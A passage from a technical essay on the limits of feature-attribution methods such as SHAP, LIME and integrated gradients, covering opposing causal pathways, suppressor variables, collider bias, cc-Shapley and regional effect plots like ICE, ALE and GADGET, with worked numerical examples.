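If X causes M, X acts through opposing pathways. If M causes X, M does, and if a hidden common cause affects both, neither does. Yet the scores are the same in all three worlds. For the case with x = 1 and m = 0.5, marginal SHAP gives 0.40 for X and −0.38 for M, conditional SHAP gives 0.17 and −0.15, and LIME on the raw values gives 0.4 and −0.76. A model trained on X alone would also be the same in all three worlds, with a score of 0.02 for X. That score equals the total effect of X only if X causes M. In the other two worlds, the total effect is twenty times larger.

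Conditional SHAP takes the dependence between features into account but ignores its causal direction. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out that it can therefore include "anti-causal" effects, in which learning an effect changes the expected value of its cause. This happens in the running example. When only M is known, the conditional value is −0.30, because m = 0.5 suggests that X is about 0.2. If M causes X, setting M to 0.5 would also give an average outcome of −0.30. If X causes M, setting M would not change X, and the average outcome would be −0.38. When only X is known, the conditional value is 0.02, which matches the average outcome of setting X to that known value if X causes M, but not if M causes X.

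The same trick works for non-normal variables. Any joint distribution of two features can be written as $p(x)\,p(m \mid x)$ or as $p(m)\,p(x \mid m)$, so either feature could have come first. An analyst can sometimes rule out one direction by assuming something about the form of the mechanism or the noise, but that assumption has to come from outside the scores.

### Implementation invariance

Networks A and B get the same scores, as required by implementation invariance, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Under this requirement, an attribution method should give the same scores to any two networks that return the same output for every input.

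Their first reason is that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. Their second is that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so several parameter settings produce the same function, and the random starting point of training may decide which one the network ends up with. If a bank trained its model twice and got the same function both times, an applicant whose explanation changed between the two would have good reason to complain.

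*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the opposite view of the same axiom, noting that without it, attributions may carry information about the network's architecture. Tracing pathways inside a network requires that information. According to this paper, SHAP satisfies the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LIME does too, and acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

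Some methods do break the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two equivalent networks:

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), SHAP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second under its basic rule. Breaking the axiom isn't enough to reveal opposing pathways, though, because in network A the same rule adds the +3 and the −2 and gives 1.

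Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a common version of SHAP, is also an exception. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, confirm that exact marginal and conditional scores depend only on the function and the distribution of the features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to approximate conditional scores, but its scores also depend on the layout of the tree. When a feature is unknown, it follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by how many training rows went each way.

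To show the effect, they built two decision trees that compute the same function of two features but split on them in opposite orders. The output is 2.03 if $X_2$ is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if $X_1$ is negative and 2 if $X_1$ is positive. For the 27% of cases that get a prediction of 1, their numbers give these scores:

| Method and tree | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that splits on $X_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
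| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that splits on $X_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal SHAP, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The two features swap places, even though the trees always make the same predictions. But the difference comes from row counts at the splits, and each feature still gets a single number, so an analyst learns nothing about opposing routes. The exception also doesn't affect the argument about causes in the world, because the three worlds produce the same data and would lead to the same trees.

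### The impossibility theorems

Networks A and B behave identically and differ only in their inner workings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers a different problem, in which two models behave differently near a case but still get the same score.

Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is SHAP's additivity property. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

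The theorems also assume that the feature can vary within an interval around the case's value and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow any chosen pattern inside the interval and continue as straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

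Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any behaviour near the case with any score. For example, suppose there is one feature, the case is x = 0, the baseline is x = 3, and the user wants to know what the model f does between −1 and 1. The score is f(0) − f(3).

- The first model rises through the interval, with f(x) = x, then falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 1 to −2 at x = 3.
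- The second model falls through the interval, with f(x) = −x, then continues falling more slowly from −1 at x = 1 to −2 at x = 3.

Both models get a score of 0 − (−2) = 2, but near the case, increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends on the output at 3, but the user wants to know how the output changes near 0.

The main theorem follows from this. Suppose a user must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", using only the scores. For each hypothesis, take the user's lowest probability of deciding correctly across all models that fit it. These two probabilities sum to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with a half for each.

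This result is about guarantees, so scores could still be useful for the models people train. To test that, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried two tasks. The first was recourse, or deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output. The second was detecting spurious features, or deciding whether the output responds to small changes in something the model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets.

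The recourse test was hard on SHAP because the researchers took a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would help, as some published applications do. This reading can fail even in a linear model, where a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative score when its value is below average. A user who accounted for the baseline would have done better on simple models, but the theorem still rules out any guarantee for rich ones.

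Their remedy is to skip the scores and query the model directly. To test whether the model responds to a feature, a user can change the feature at random many times, run the model each time, and check whether the output ever moves by more than some threshold. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, the user can calculate in advance how many runs are needed. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow questions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give similar advice in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* for disputes such as a refused loan. The bank can choose among many possible explanations, so they argue that an examiner would usually do better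 to test the decisions directly.

These theorems show what users can't infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as marginal SHAP does. People often misdescribe them. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarize them as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems don't cover LIME, which is neither complete nor linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work.

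The theorems also differ from the argument about pathways. Bilodeau and colleagues ask about the function itself, so more queries can answer their question, but queries can't reveal the pathways because those are not part of the function. In the running example, the model is linear and LIME recovers its coefficients exactly, so the theorems don't apply, yet the pathways are still undetermined. An analyst who follows the remedy, raises x by one unit in the input and runs the model again will see the output rise by 0.4 in all three worlds.

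*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), despite its similar name, is a separate result about rankings of strongly correlated features. Its version for conditional SHAP applies when the features have equal causal effects. X and M have unequal effects, so their ranking might be perfectly stable without indicating how they are connected.

### The defence: the scores describe the model, not the mechanism

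A defender of SHAP can accept the proof and still argue that the scores correctly measure net contribution, and that the mistake is to read them as an account of a mechanism. Chen and colleagues defend the scores along these lines when they describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. Carriero and colleagues are more critical of how people use explanations in medicine, but they also accept that these methods are good tools for description.

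This defence works for many purposes. Someone who wants to know how far x moved network A's output from the baseline should get the answer 1 and does not need the +3 and −2.

However, "true to the model" is slightly overstated, because the scores are true only to the function that the model computes. Networks A and B are different models, and an engineer about to remove a unit would need to know which one is in use. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a score is an unreliable guide even to how the function behaves near the case.

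The defence also fails for some questions that are only about the model's output, because the answer can depend on which feature causes which. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the running example's model, and an applicant raises X by one unit in real life. If X causes M, then M rises by 0.5 and the score rises by only 0.02, but if M causes X, then M doesn't change and the score rises by 0.4. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their loan experiment by resetting features in the model's input while holding the others fixed, which real applicants can't always do.

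In their gene experiment, conditional scores did better at recovering a mechanism in the world, but this does not support a stronger defence because the experiment did not test whether scores can separate pathways. The simulated drug response was the sum of the chosen genes plus noise, so each of those genes had one direct, positive route. Conditional scores did better because they share credit among correlated genes. When the researchers switched to a type of regression that shares the weight itself among correlated genes, marginal scores also recovered more genes, and the fitting took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation had taken six hours. The experiment is good evidence that scores can help biologists choose genes to test.

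SHAP scores can describe the data accurately and still lead to a harmful decision, as Carriero and colleagues show with a simulated hospital. In their simulation, diabetes causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, but the model has no feature for diabetes. Insulin prescription is therefore the strongest predictor of kidney disease, although it has no effect on the kidneys. A doctor who stopped prescribing insulin because of the SHAP scores would probably harm patients. The researchers add that a fully transparent model would have the same problem, so a reader can't avoid it just by choosing a simpler model.

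### What "cannot" covers

The proof covers the scores and anything else an analyst could calculate from the function and the distribution of inputs, including a complete table of the model's outputs, because step 2 works the same way for all of them. The scores can still match the pathway effects. In the running example, the marginal scores match the effects of X exactly if X causes M, but an analyst who has only the scores can't know whether they match.

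Some opposition, however, is visible in the function itself. Anyone who can run the "exactly one is on" model can find the +1 and −1 that SHAP averages to 0.

The proof also doesn't apply once the analyst adds information from elsewhere. Suppose LIME gives coefficients of 0.4 for X and −0.76 for M, and the analyst knows from a causal diagram that X causes M and that they share no hidden cause. A regression of M on X gives a slope of 0.5, so the effect of X through M is −0.76 × 0.5 = −0.38, alongside a direct effect of 0.4. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a method that includes the diagram in the calculation. The method keeps implementation invariance as long as the diagram and its mechanisms stay fixed, but changing either is meant to change the scores. Errors in the diagram can therefore make the separation wrong.

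For pathways inside a model, the missing information is in the network. Anyone who can read network A's weights can see the 3 and the 2, although larger networks require experiments on their units. A correct diagram of the world would not help an analyst tell network A from network B. And reading every weight of the running example's model would not reveal whether X causes M, because the weights are the same in all three worlds.

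## When a negative score does not mean the variable lowers the outcome

A feature can get a negative score even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose the outcome is z, feature 1 is z + d, and feature 2 is d, where d is noise that is independent of z. Feature 2 alone is useless for predicting z. But subtracting it from feature 1 removes the noise, so the best model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2,$$

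which predicts z perfectly.

Statisticians call feature 2 a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the outcome but helps the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model then has to correct each patient's blood pressure for age. If blood pressure rises with age and higher blood pressure is associated with higher risk, the correction gives age a negative weight, and a reader might conclude that aging protects against the disease.

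To put numbers on this, let z and d have normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and take a case with z = 1 and d = 2. The features are then 3 and 2, and the prediction is 1. Marginal SHAP gives feature 1 a score of +3 and feature 2 a score of −2. LIME on the raw values gives coefficients of 1 and −1. (The SHAP score for feature 2 is −d, so it would be positive in a case where d was below average, but the LIME coefficient is always negative.)

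Conditional SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 1.25 and feature 2 a score of −0.25. If feature 2 is added first, the expected outcome doesn't change, because d carries no information about z. If feature 1 is added first, the expected outcome rises to 1.5, and learning that d = 2 then lowers it to 1. So the conditional version also gives a negative score to a feature unrelated to the outcome.

### One model in three worlds

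Neither feature affects z in this scenario, so +3 and −2 do not represent opposing pathways, though someone looking for such pathways could easily mistake them for a pair. The same model would also be the best one in two other scenarios, where feature 2 does affect the outcome.

In one of them, the two features are independent causes of the outcome, $y = x_1 - x_2$, and feature 2 really does lower it. In the other, feature 2 also causes feature 1:

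$$x_1 = x_2 + u, \qquad y = x_1 - x_2,$$

where u is independent of feature 2 and has mean 0 and variance 1. Raising feature 2 by one unit now lowers the outcome by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through feature 1. This is inconsistent mediation with complete cancellation.

| World | Marginal SHAP score of feature 2 | Correlation of feature 2 with the outcome | Effect of +1 in feature 2, feature 1 fixed | Effect of +1 in feature 2, feature 1 free to respond |
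|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent cause | −2 | −0.58 | −1 | −1 |
| Opposing pathways | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The correlation distinguishes the independent cause from the other two worlds. No dataset can distinguish the suppressor from the opposing pathways, because in both worlds each case consists of two random numbers (feature 2 and the outcome) and their sum (feature 1). An experimenter could tell them apart by setting feature 1 to a fixed value, changing feature 2, and checking whether the outcome changes.

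### Which methods score suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor. In their problem, the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature 1 is the outcome plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and feature 2 is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have correlation c. The best linear model gives feature 2 a weight of

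$$-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

times the weight of feature 1. So the sign of the suppressor's weight depends only on whether the noises are positively or negatively correlated. If c = 0.8 and the noise in feature 1 is three times as large as in feature 2, the ratio is −2.4, and the feature with no relation to the outcome has by far the larger weight. Looking only at the top-ranked features would therefore not help.

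Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores. LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP give feature 2 a non-zero score when c is not zero. So do permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, and partial dependence plots, which chart the average output as one input changes. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction, also include a change to the suppressor.

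Four methods give exactly zero for feature 2 in the example at the start of this section. Pattern replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. M-plots chart the average prediction among real cases that share a value of the feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. The fourth method is a version of the Shapley value that divides up the share of variance the model explains. It gives zero only when the analyst computes it from one fixed model instead of retraining the model for each set of features.

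*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans et al., 2017) used the same kind of example earlier to test methods designed for neural networks. It showed that DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation do not give the correct explanation even for a linear model. Since a linear model is a very simple neural network, the paper argued that there is little reason to trust a method on a network with millions of parameters if it fails on a linear model.

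The algebra covers only small linear problems. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in SHAP and several other methods in simulations on larger synthetic data, but it says the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

Common tests of explanations would not reveal the error. Many of them delete a feature that the explanation marks as important and check whether the model gets worse. In the example, setting the weight of feature 2 to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting the average, so a method that gave feature 2 a large score would pass.

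### The proposed requirement

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly invented explanation methods first and looked for uses afterwards. They want researchers to start by finding out what users need to know, then state it formally, design a method for it, and check that method by proof and on synthetic data with known answers. They would leave properties such as robustness until last.

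Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property as a first formal criterion. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome. SHAP and LIME lack this property, which Haufe and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for the things people want from explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding something to intervene on.

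Newer methods are designed to satisfy it for non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes PatternLocal, which converts the weights of a local surrogate, such as the one LIME fits, in the same way Pattern does. PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of synthetic images.

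The property works well against suppressors, but it can hide opposing pathways. When two pathways cancel exactly, the feature has no association with the outcome, so a method with this property must score it as unimportant. The pathways nearly cancel in the running example, where Pattern would give X a value of 0.02 and M a value of −0.75. X would look almost irrelevant despite its direct effect of 0.4.

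Interactions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose each input in the "exactly one is on" model is on half the time, independently of the other. The two inputs together determine the output, but neither alone carries any information about it, so a method that scores features one at a time would rate both as irrelevant.

### Collider bias and cc-Shapley

The negative weight on a suppressor has a causal explanation. Feature 1 is a common effect of z and d, which are unrelated across all cases. But among cases where feature 1 equals 3, a larger d leaves less for z to contribute, so the two are negatively related. Causal researchers call a common effect a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram, and they call the association created by conditioning on it collider bias.

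Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise},$$

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But consider a glucose reading of 130. By their formula, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 units and less than 0.1% after 100 units, because a large breakfast explains the reading without diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get negative Shapley values when intake is high, as if a big breakfast prevented the disease.

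In a second simulation, collider bias reverses the sign of a real cause's Shapley values. A higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, which is 12% at an index of 25 and 27% at an index of 35. Diabetes and body mass index both raise two measurements, current blood glucose and average blood sugar. A model that predicts diabetes from body mass index and these two measurements gives a high body mass index negative Shapley values.

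The sign reverses because SHAP averages the contribution of body mass index over every order in which the variables can be added. In a third of these orders, body mass index comes first and its contribution has the right sign. In the rest, at least one of the measurements is already known. If the average-sugar reading is 18 on the simulation's scale, for example, the equations make diabetes almost certain at a body mass index of 25 but almost rule it out at 35, where the patient's weight accounts for the reading. A high index therefore counts as strong evidence against diabetes, and in the average this outweighs its true effect. The equations are invented and separate patients with and without diabetes much more sharply than real measurements do, so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

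Martin and Haufe's remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley weights and changes what it means for the other features to be known. The ordinary contribution of feature $X_j$ to a coalition S compares two predictions from observed values. The new one is

$$E[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \text{do}(S)],$$

where do(S) means that somebody sets the features in S to their values by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose to 130 would cut its connection to breakfast and diabetes, so the reading would no longer make one evidence against the other. The feature under study, $X_j$, is still only observed. That matters because glucose is an effect of diabetes: setting it would say nothing about the disease, but observing it does.

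With this change, carbohydrates score exactly zero. An index of 35 scores about +0.14, the risk at that index minus the average risk. Causal Shapley values, an earlier method that intervenes on every feature in the coalition, still give high carbohydrate intake a negative score in the breakfast example.

The definition also gives different scores in the two worlds that no dataset can distinguish. Feature 2 scores 0 if it is a suppressor and −1 if it acts through opposing pathways. But the −1 is the average of a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −2, so it still mixes the pathways. In the running example, X would score 0.21, halfway between its total effect of 0.02 and its direct effect of 0.40. The scores also lose additivity, since in the suppressor world they are 1.25 and 0 while the prediction is 1.

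Martin and Haufe tested the method on real measurements of eight signalling proteins from a well-known 2005 study, with each concentration sorted into three levels. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. They took the causal diagram from the earlier research, fitted a model of each protein given its causes, drew 10,000 simulated samples to train the predictors and computed scores on 10,000 more. On its own, a higher level of PKC went with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. Many cases with a high level of P38 also got negative ordinary Shapley values, and cc-Shapley was again closer to the result for P38 alone. For Jnk, the methods roughly agreed.

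This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the cases came from a model built on the assumed diagram, and nobody knows the correct score for PKC. The result shows that the choice of method matters for real proteins, but it doesn't show that cc-Shapley was right.

The method depends on knowing the causal diagram, with no hidden common causes. In most applications, experts would have to supply the diagram, though software can sometimes find it. In a test on 3,000 random linear systems of nine variables, Martin and Haufe recovered it from the data alone, using an algorithm that works when the relations are linear and the noise is not normal. When the known feature was mainly a collider, conditioning on it changed the coefficient of the feature under study, but intervening on it did not. The method also needs two fitted models for every feature and coalition, and it doesn't suit images,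 where a given pixel has no fixed meaning across pictures.

### What "irrelevant" can mean

Whether a suppressor is irrelevant depends on the definition of irrelevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several kinds that people often confuse. The table applies these definitions to a suppressor and to a cause that acts only through a measured mediator, as smoking acts through hypertension in the simulated kidney patients. It assumes the best possible model in each case.

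| Kind of irrelevance | Definition | Suppressor irrelevant? | Fully mediated cause irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing the input never changes the model's output | No | Yes |
| Marginal | The feature is independent of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information once the others are known | No | Yes |
| Risk-based | Dropping the feature does not make the best predictions worse | No | Yes |
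| Causal | Intervening on the feature does not change the outcome | Yes | No |

The answers for the two features are opposite in every row. An analyst looking for causes with a method built to detect functional relevance would keep the suppressor and discard the cause.

A feature whose opposing pathways cancel exactly gets the same five answers as a suppressor. It also counts as causally irrelevant, because causal irrelevance is defined by the total effect. We could distinguish the two only by asking about the separate pathways, such as what happens to the outcome if feature 1 stays fixed.

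Raskutti and colleagues also ask what a score of zero proves. Mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, is zero exactly when a feature is marginally irrelevant. Leave-one-covariate-out, which compares the best achievable error with and without a feature, identifies risk-based irrelevance for the chosen type of model. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with a synthetic copy, limit the expected share of conditionally irrelevant features among those selected but do not prove that any particular feature is irrelevant.

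Integrated gradients and causal Shapley values always give a score of zero to a feature that is irrelevant in the sense the method targets, but they can also give zero to a relevant feature whose contributions cancel. Raskutti and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has shown how often this cancellation happens in practice. Shapley values based on prediction error don't guarantee a zero score even for irrelevant features. They can give credit to a fully mediated cause, because it improves the prediction in coalitions that don't yet contain the mediator.

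One proposed fix, MinShap, reports a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. In simulated causal chains, it correctly gave the earlier features a score of zero. But it also gave zero to every feature in simulations where features mattered only in combination. In a study of 461 tumour samples, it gave zero to all 300 molecular features, many of which were strongly correlated.

Causal irrelevance is the hardest kind of irrelevance to establish from data. If an experimenter assigns the feature at random, causal and marginal irrelevance coincide, and a test of association is enough to assess both. Without randomization, the analyst needs causal assumptions.

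### The reply that the model does use the suppressor

The defence that the scores describe the model, not the mechanism, also applies to suppressors. Raising the input $x_2$ by one unit lowers the output of $x_1 - x_2$ by one unit, and a score of zero would hide that. In this sense, marginal SHAP is what Chen and colleagues call true to the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it as giving credit only to features the model uses.

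Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs this kind of information, but question what "using" a feature means here. The model's output equals z, so when d rises, both features rise and the prediction does not change. The model uses feature 2 to make its predictions insensitive to d.

The difference matters in an audit for discrimination. Suppose feature 2 records a protected attribute that shifts applicants' test scores but has no bearing on how well they would do the job. An auditor might take its score of −2 as proof that the model penalizes people for the attribute, and demand removing the feature. That would make the predictions depend on the attribute, because the best model without feature 2 is $0.5x_1$, whose output rises by 0.5 for each unit of d. Yet the attribute would no longer appear in the explanation. A non-zero score on a protected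 attribute can also be a sign of real discrimination, and the auditor cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

Defending the score this way means no longer reading its sign as showing how the variable affects the outcome. In the blood pressure example, age's negative weight means that the model predicts less disease for older patients than for younger ones with the same blood pressure. That describes the model correctly, and the prediction is right for those patients, but growing older does not lower anyone's risk.

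## Effects that change sign with context

A variable can help in one context and harm in another, as gefitinib did depending on the EGFR mutation. Anyone who can run a model that has learned such a pattern can find the opposite effects in its outputs.

A small example is

$$f(x, z) = x(2z - 1),$$

where x and z are each 0 or 1, independently and equally often. Switching x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if z = 1 and lowers it by 1 if z = 0, so the average effect of x is zero. When x = 1 and z = 1, marginal SHAP gives x a score of +0.25. When x = 1 and z = 0, the score is −0.25. Both signs are right, but neither score shows that z determines the sign. The scores are also only a quarter of the size of the switch. The baseline halves them, because x is already 1 in half of the data, and SHAP halves them again by sharing the joint effect with z.

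### Average curves and individual curves

To draw a partial dependence curve for feature j, an analyst gives every case in the data the same value of that feature, leaves the other features alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

$$\text{PD}_j(x_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_j, x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features of case i. In the example, the average is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The line is flat, just as it would be if the model ignored x.

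*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, instead of averaging across cases. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the example, half of the ICE curves rise from 0 to 1 and half fall from 0 to −1.

Goldstein and colleagues tested this idea by simulating 1,000 cases in which one feature had a slope of +5 or −5, depending on the sign of another feature. When they trained a tree-based model on these cases, its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but its ICE curves clearly went in two directions. In a second model, which predicted median home values in Boston neighbourhoods, the average curve for the age of the homes was also almost flat, but some individual curves rose and others fell. Colouring the curves by the number of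 rooms showed that predicted values tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall elsewhere.

The researchers themselves chose to colour the curves by number of rooms. ICE curves show that a feature's effect varies, but the analyst has to guess what causes the variation, and the colours become hard to read when several features interact.

### Accumulated local effects

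Partial dependence and ICE both run the model on combinations of values that may never occur, which is the problem marginal SHAP has with correlated features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each case whose value lies in an interval, move the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, leave the other features alone, and record the change in output.
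3. Average the changes within each interval, then add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

Each case moves only a short distance from its real value, so the model stays close to data it has seen. For a smooth model and very short intervals, the result is

$$\text{ALE}_j(x_j) = \int_{x_j^{\min}}^{x_j} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\,\Big|\,X_j = t\right] dt.$$

*midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) compared partial dependence and ALE curves on 50 neural networks trained with two strongly correlated features. The networks were accurate where there was data but often wrong where there was none. These errors distorted the partial dependence curves, but the ALE curves followed the true function in every trial.

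ALE still averages local changes, though. In the example, the step from x = 0 to x = 1 averages changes of +1 and −1, so the ALE curve is also flat. *RHALE* (2023) adds a measure of how much the local changes vary around their average. If that spread is large, the feature may matter even though the curve is flat.

### Splitting the data where the effect changes

Regional effect plots search for the variable that changes the effect and draw a separate curve for each group. *REPID* (2022) did this for one feature at a time, using a decision tree to find the groups. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, extended the idea to several features at once and to ALE and SHAP as well as partial dependence. Their algorithm, GADGET, works as follows:

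1. Compute the feature's effect separately for every case, for example as an ICE curve shifted to have a mean of zero.
2. Try dividing the data at each value of each candidate feature, and measure how far the individual effects lie from the average effect of their group.
3. Keep the division that leaves the least variation, and repeat within each group until further divisions bring little improvement.

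In the example, splitting the data by z leaves no variation within either group. The curve for x rises by 1 in one group and falls by 1 in the other.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a noisier version, in which the slope of $X_1$ was +3 when $X_3$ was positive and −3 otherwise. With a neural network trained on 500 cases, GADGET split the data at $X_3$ = −0.003, and this single split removed 98.6% of the variation in the effect of $X_1$. When they used SHAP scores instead of ICE curves, the slopes in the two groups were half as steep, because SHAP gives half of the interaction to $X_3$.

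Correlation makes the search less reliable. The test was repeated 30 times at each of several levels of correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$. Up to 0.7, every version of the algorithm split on $X_3$ first. At 0.9, with a neural network, the ALE version still did so in every run, compared with 97% of runs for the SHAP version and 70% for the partial dependence version.

The algorithm can also split on the wrong feature. In another simulation, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ interacted, but GADGET sometimes split on $X_3$, which was almost a copy of $X_2$. To screen out such features, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, and measure how much each feature's effect varies when there is nothing real to learn. They keep only features whose effects vary more than that in the original model. This removed $X_3$ in their simulation. But the screening tests only what the model has learned,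 so finding out whether the effect changes in the world requires evidence like the gefitinib trial.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that reports how much of the model's behaviour the curves capture. Gkolemis and colleagues trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals. One curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in its predictions, and adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%. Most of the gain came from the hour of the day, whose effect has two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days. When they checked nine other packages in July 2026, only one, a research package, drew regional curves automatically.

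### Main effects and interactions

Functional decomposition writes the whole model as a sum of simpler functions. With two features, x and z, the sum is

$$f(x, z) = f_\varnothing + f_x(x) + f_z(z) + f_{xz}(x, z).$$

The constant $f_\varnothing$ is usually the average prediction. The main effects $f_x$ and $f_z$ depend on one feature each, and the interaction $f_{xz}$ is the two features' joint contribution minus their main effects. With more features, each feature has a main effect, each pair has an interaction, and each larger group has its own term.

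With the coalition values $v(S)$ that SHAP uses, the main effect of a feature is $v(\{j\}) - v(\varnothing)$, and the interaction of two features is

$$v(\{j,k\}) - v(\{j\}) - v(\{k\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

When x = 1 and z = 1 in the example, these values are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the interaction is 0.5. The table gives the full decomposition, in which the main effects and the interaction add up to the output.

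| x | z | Output | Main effect of x | Main effect of z | Interaction | SHAP score of x | SHAP score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Each SHAP score is the feature's main effect plus half of the interaction. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, give the general rule, which is that SHAP divides every term equally among the features in it:

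$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

Shapley interaction values report joint effects separately instead of dividing them up. With more than two features, the interaction of i and j can depend on which other features are known, so the Shapley interaction index averages over coalitions:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

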